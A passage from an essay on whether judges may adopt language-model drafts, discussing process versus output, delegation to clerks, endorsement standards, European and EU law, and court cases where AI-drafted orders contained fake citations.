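Teachers have the same problem with essays, and at least two of the three scholars have replaced take-home exams with supervised ones. The scholars also cite the mathematician Ramanujan, who credited a goddess with his results. Where a proof comes from does not affect whether it is valid. But if a judge admitted that a divine message had dictated her ruling, or that her pet octopus had picked the winner by choosing a box of food, even the best-written opinion would not justify the ruling.

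The octopus example, like the bribed judge example, doesn't show that a language model's process is equally bad. An octopus knows nothing about the case, whereas the language models in the experiments described earlier responded to precedents, purposes and facts, if imperfectly. But the third step requires only that language models will argue either side on request, which they plainly do.

Sobel and colleagues would give weight to a method that researchers had validated by experiment, or to outputs that an opponent had challenged. So both sides want tests, but Volokh would test how readers react to the text, while his critics want evidence about how it was produced.

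Their comparison with juries helps their argument less. A jury gives no reasons, and people accept its verdict because they trust the way jurors deliberate. People wouldn't accept a coin toss, even though it would be cheaper. This supports the claim that process matters, but it also shows that a legal system can bind people without giving them reasons, so public reason-giving can't be the only source of a court's authority.

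Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks what would remain in dispute if an AI reproduced human legal reasoning perfectly. He calls bias, error and secrecy "easy" problems because people can imagine solving them. The hard problem is whether the perfect output would be law in the full sense. Patients accept a successful operation whoever performs it, but the authority of law may depend on human deliberation. Avery also cites evidence that people see law as less authoritative when a machine wrote it. These attitudes may change with familiarity, and an unpopular judgment still binds, but courts can hardly ignore them because they depend on people obeying without force.

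### Drafts by other people

In *Ghostwriting the Government*, Dooling (2025) extends the concern about process to human writers. She argues that an official with a duty to reason can breach it by letting someone else write the reasons. People find the gaps in their thinking as they write, so an official who skips the writing can easily skip the thinking. A contractor's draft is therefore as much of a problem as a chatbot's. *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling's summary of the argument, adds that editing an outsider's draft does not solve the problem, because a busy official will tend to accept its framing.

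The argument is strongest for American regulators, who are legally required to explain their rules. Dooling concedes that judges who write out their reasons may have no legal duty to do so. She also accepts that an agency's own staff can draft its rules, since a rule is the work of the whole agency, but she counts AI systems as outsiders.

One reply is that judges already sign drafts by their law clerks, who are mostly recent graduates. *Law Clerks, Judicial Power, and the Code of Silence*, a 2018 post on Dorf on Law, describes the chambers of the twelve federal trial judges in Atlanta in the Reagan years. In eleven of them, a clerk would take the papers on a motion, decide how it should come out and leave a draft opinion on the judge's desk. This is one person's memory, and customs differ. UK Supreme Court judges typically write their own judgments, according to the Irish magazine *Village*.

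The reply shows that courts tolerate delegation, but not that they should. Richard Posner, the father of the Posner who tested GPT-4o, wrote all his own opinions as a federal appeals judge. *How Should a Judge Be* (2016), an essay that defends delegation, quotes his warning that "he who writes the first draft controls the final product". He thought an editor would not realise how much control the first draft had.

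A language model also differs from a law clerk. A judge can ask her clerk what he left out and why, and he can tell her about doubts he never wrote down. She can ask a chatbot the same questions, but its answer may be newly generated text rather than a report of how it reached its interpretation. A clerk with odd views affects one judge's cases, whereas a popular language model could push hundreds of courts the same way. On the other hand, a judge can rerun a language model with the facts changed, or have it argue the opposite side at full strength, more times than she could reasonably ask of a clerk.

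Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, rejects the comparison between generative AI and a law clerk because a clerk experiences the world and reasons about it, while the AI merely predicts the next token. That difference describes how the text is produced, but a judge still has to read the memo to know whether it is any good. His other objection is more persuasive. When the law requires a particular official to consider a case, that official must consider it, however good the assistant is.

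### Endorsing a draft

Janeček and Sartor take a middle position. They think lawyers may use a language model to find interpretations and arguments, but should accept an interpretation only on a justification that they themselves endorse. Lawyers should also read the original sources, check the arguments and take full responsibility for the decision. The Brazilian lawyer Northon De Oliveira is stricter. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), he argues that a court's authority depends on reasons that a human judge has written and can defend. Taken literally, his condition would also undermine the authority of the eleven judges in Atlanta, so requiring endorsement seems more workable.

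A judge can easily stand behind a language model's text when the judge already knows the answer. In 2023 the English appeal judge Colin Birss said he had asked ChatGPT for a summary of an area of law and put the paragraph it produced in a judgment. Avery reports that Birss had been about to write the same thing himself, so he could tell whether it was right.

In Tom's case the judge has no settled view when she opens the draft. She may check it and sincerely endorse it, which meets Janeček and Sartor's standard. But another run of the model might have given her a draft for the other side, and she might have endorsed that one just as sincerely. Her endorsement would show that she can defend the reasons, but not that she weighed them against the alternative.

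Janeček and Sartor themselves warn that lawyers may passively endorse the machine's output, a temptation that grows with the caseload. Pasquale describes a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a Google AI system draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would review each draft, then sign or revise it. The department hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee could read a short ruling in that time but could hardly compare it with the hearing transcript. An appeal might not correct a resulting mistake, because a Nevada court can't replace the referee's judgment of the facts with its own.

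In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister who had to consider written representations about a site sacred to Aboriginal women relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to apply his own mind to the representations. Justice Kiefel explained that with only a summary he would be considering "someone else's view of them". Justice Burchett accepted that assistants could help find out what the documents said, but the minister had to judge their worth himself. American law has a weaker version of this idea. An appeals court, cited by the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, warned that an agency may fail in its duty to consider public comments if it depends on badly skewed staff summaries.

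A court can sometimes establish that an official didn't properly consider a case. In *Carrascalao*, a 2017 Australian immigration case with over 700 pages of material, the evidence showed that the minister had spent at most 43 minutes on two files before cancelling both visas. The court held that this wasn't long enough. Such evidence is rare, though, and an official who knows the rule can leave a file open to make it look as if she spent longer on it. Pasquale discusses the law professor Adam Samaha, who considered "thoughtfulness audits" of officials but doubted that anyone could define or verify rubber-stamping cheaply.

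A judge who wants to guard against it in herself could read the parties' arguments first, note which way she leans and what would change her mind, and then read the strongest draft for each side. The note wouldn't prove to Tom's parents that she thought hard, but it would make it harder for the first draft to determine her decision without her noticing.

Pasquale accepts automation where the stakes are low and the facts simple, such as ticketing a driver caught on camera running a red light, as long as people can easily appeal to a human. A fine for Tom would also be small, but his case isn't simple because the meaning of the rule is in dispute.

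The third demand is easier to enforce than the second, because a court can refuse to let officials blame the tool. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* describes a case about DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, which had used ChatGPT to choose research grants to cancel. The court held that DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the rationales, so the classifications were "the Government's own". The people who lost their grants therefore have someone to sue, though the ruling can't ensure that an official read their applications.

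### What the law requires

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair and public hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. It doesn't mention reasons, but the European Court of Human Rights has long held that a fair hearing includes them. A court need not answer every point in detail, but it must answer any point that could decide the case, as the Court held in *Ruiz Torija v Spain* (1994), where an appeal court had ignored a tenant's argument that his landlord had sued too late. If Tom's parents argued that the by-laws define vehicles as motorised, a judgment that ignored this argument would probably fail the test, whoever drafted it.

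In *Helle v Finland* (1997), the Court allowed an appeal court to adopt a lower court's reasoning, provided that the appeal court had really addressed the essential issues and had not just endorsed the earlier findings. That condition doesn't depend on whether a human wrote the borrowed text, so a judge who signs a language model's draft could plausibly be asked whether they really addressed the essential issues.

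In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judge's use of ChatGPT in a case about whether a health insurer had to waive fees for an autistic child's treatment. The appeal judge had ruled for the child and included ChatGPT's answers to his questions in the ruling. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because he had reached and reasoned his decision before he consulted ChatGPT. It said that judges must disclose such use, verify the answers and never let AI replace their own reasoning, and it ordered the country's judicial council to issue guidelines. The timing made this an easy case, much like that of Lord Justice Birss. The ruling offers less guidance on a judge who reaches a decision while reading a chatbot's draft.

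The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. Its preamble says that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". People who are significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems have a right under Article 86 to an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Tom's parents would learn from this that a machine was involved, which a signed judgment might not reveal. But to get a reply to their arguments, they would need to rely on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights or national law.

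The high-risk rules for courts were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed during 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably be of little use before then. The high-risk category also depends on what a system is intended for, and a judge who types a question into a general-purpose chatbot may be using something its maker never intended for courts.

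### Judgments drafted with AI

In 2025, staff of two US federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, used generative AI to draft orders. Pasquale reports that the orders misquoted state law, attributed fake quotations to defendants and named people who had nothing to do with the case. The judges withdrew the orders and later told the Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT and a clerk had used Perplexity. The clerk analogy failed in practice here because, as the judges also explained, the drafts went out without both courts' usual review of assistants' work.

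A Georgia trial judge signed a divorce order that the husband's lawyer had drafted, and it relied on cases that did not exist. The state's Court of Appeals threw out the order in June 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected that the fake cases came from AI but could not be sure. Whether they did made little difference to the wife, because the judge had adopted her opponent's reasons without checking the cases cited.

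A judge in the Argentine province of Chubut convicted a man of robbery in a ruling that still contained a chatbot's remark that the section was ready to copy and paste. In October 2025 an appeal court annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before another judge, because it could not tell how far the reasoning was the judge's own. The rest of the ruling may have been sound, which would have counted in its favour on Volokh's test, but the appeal court considered the doubt about who had done the reasoning enough to annul the conviction.

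Indian courts disagreed about a similar problem. A trial judge in Andhra Pradesh had cited four non-existent rulings from an AI tool in a property dispute. In January 2026 the state's High Court let the order stand because its legal principles were correct. The Supreme Court took up the matter the next month and said that deciding a case on fake rulings would be misconduct, not just an error. The losing side had received reasons it could not examine, because the cited rulings did not exist. The High Court's approach makes sense only if the sole question is whether the result is right.

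These cases came to light because somebody left a trace, such as a false citation or a stray remark. A careful judge who adopts a clean draft without thinking leaves no trace, so the known cases are weak evidence of how common the practice is. Judges also lack good official tools. Ho and Martin, writing in Lawfare in August 2026, say most American judges can only do without the most advanced systems, try them through personal accounts on consumer terms, or use whatever comes with their legal research software.

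Disclosure at least gives the parties something to test. In September 2025 a British tax tribunal judge, Christopher McNall, said in a decision that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the documents, that he had checked the summaries, and that he had weighed the arguments himself. The parties had the same documents, so either could look for points the summaries had left out.
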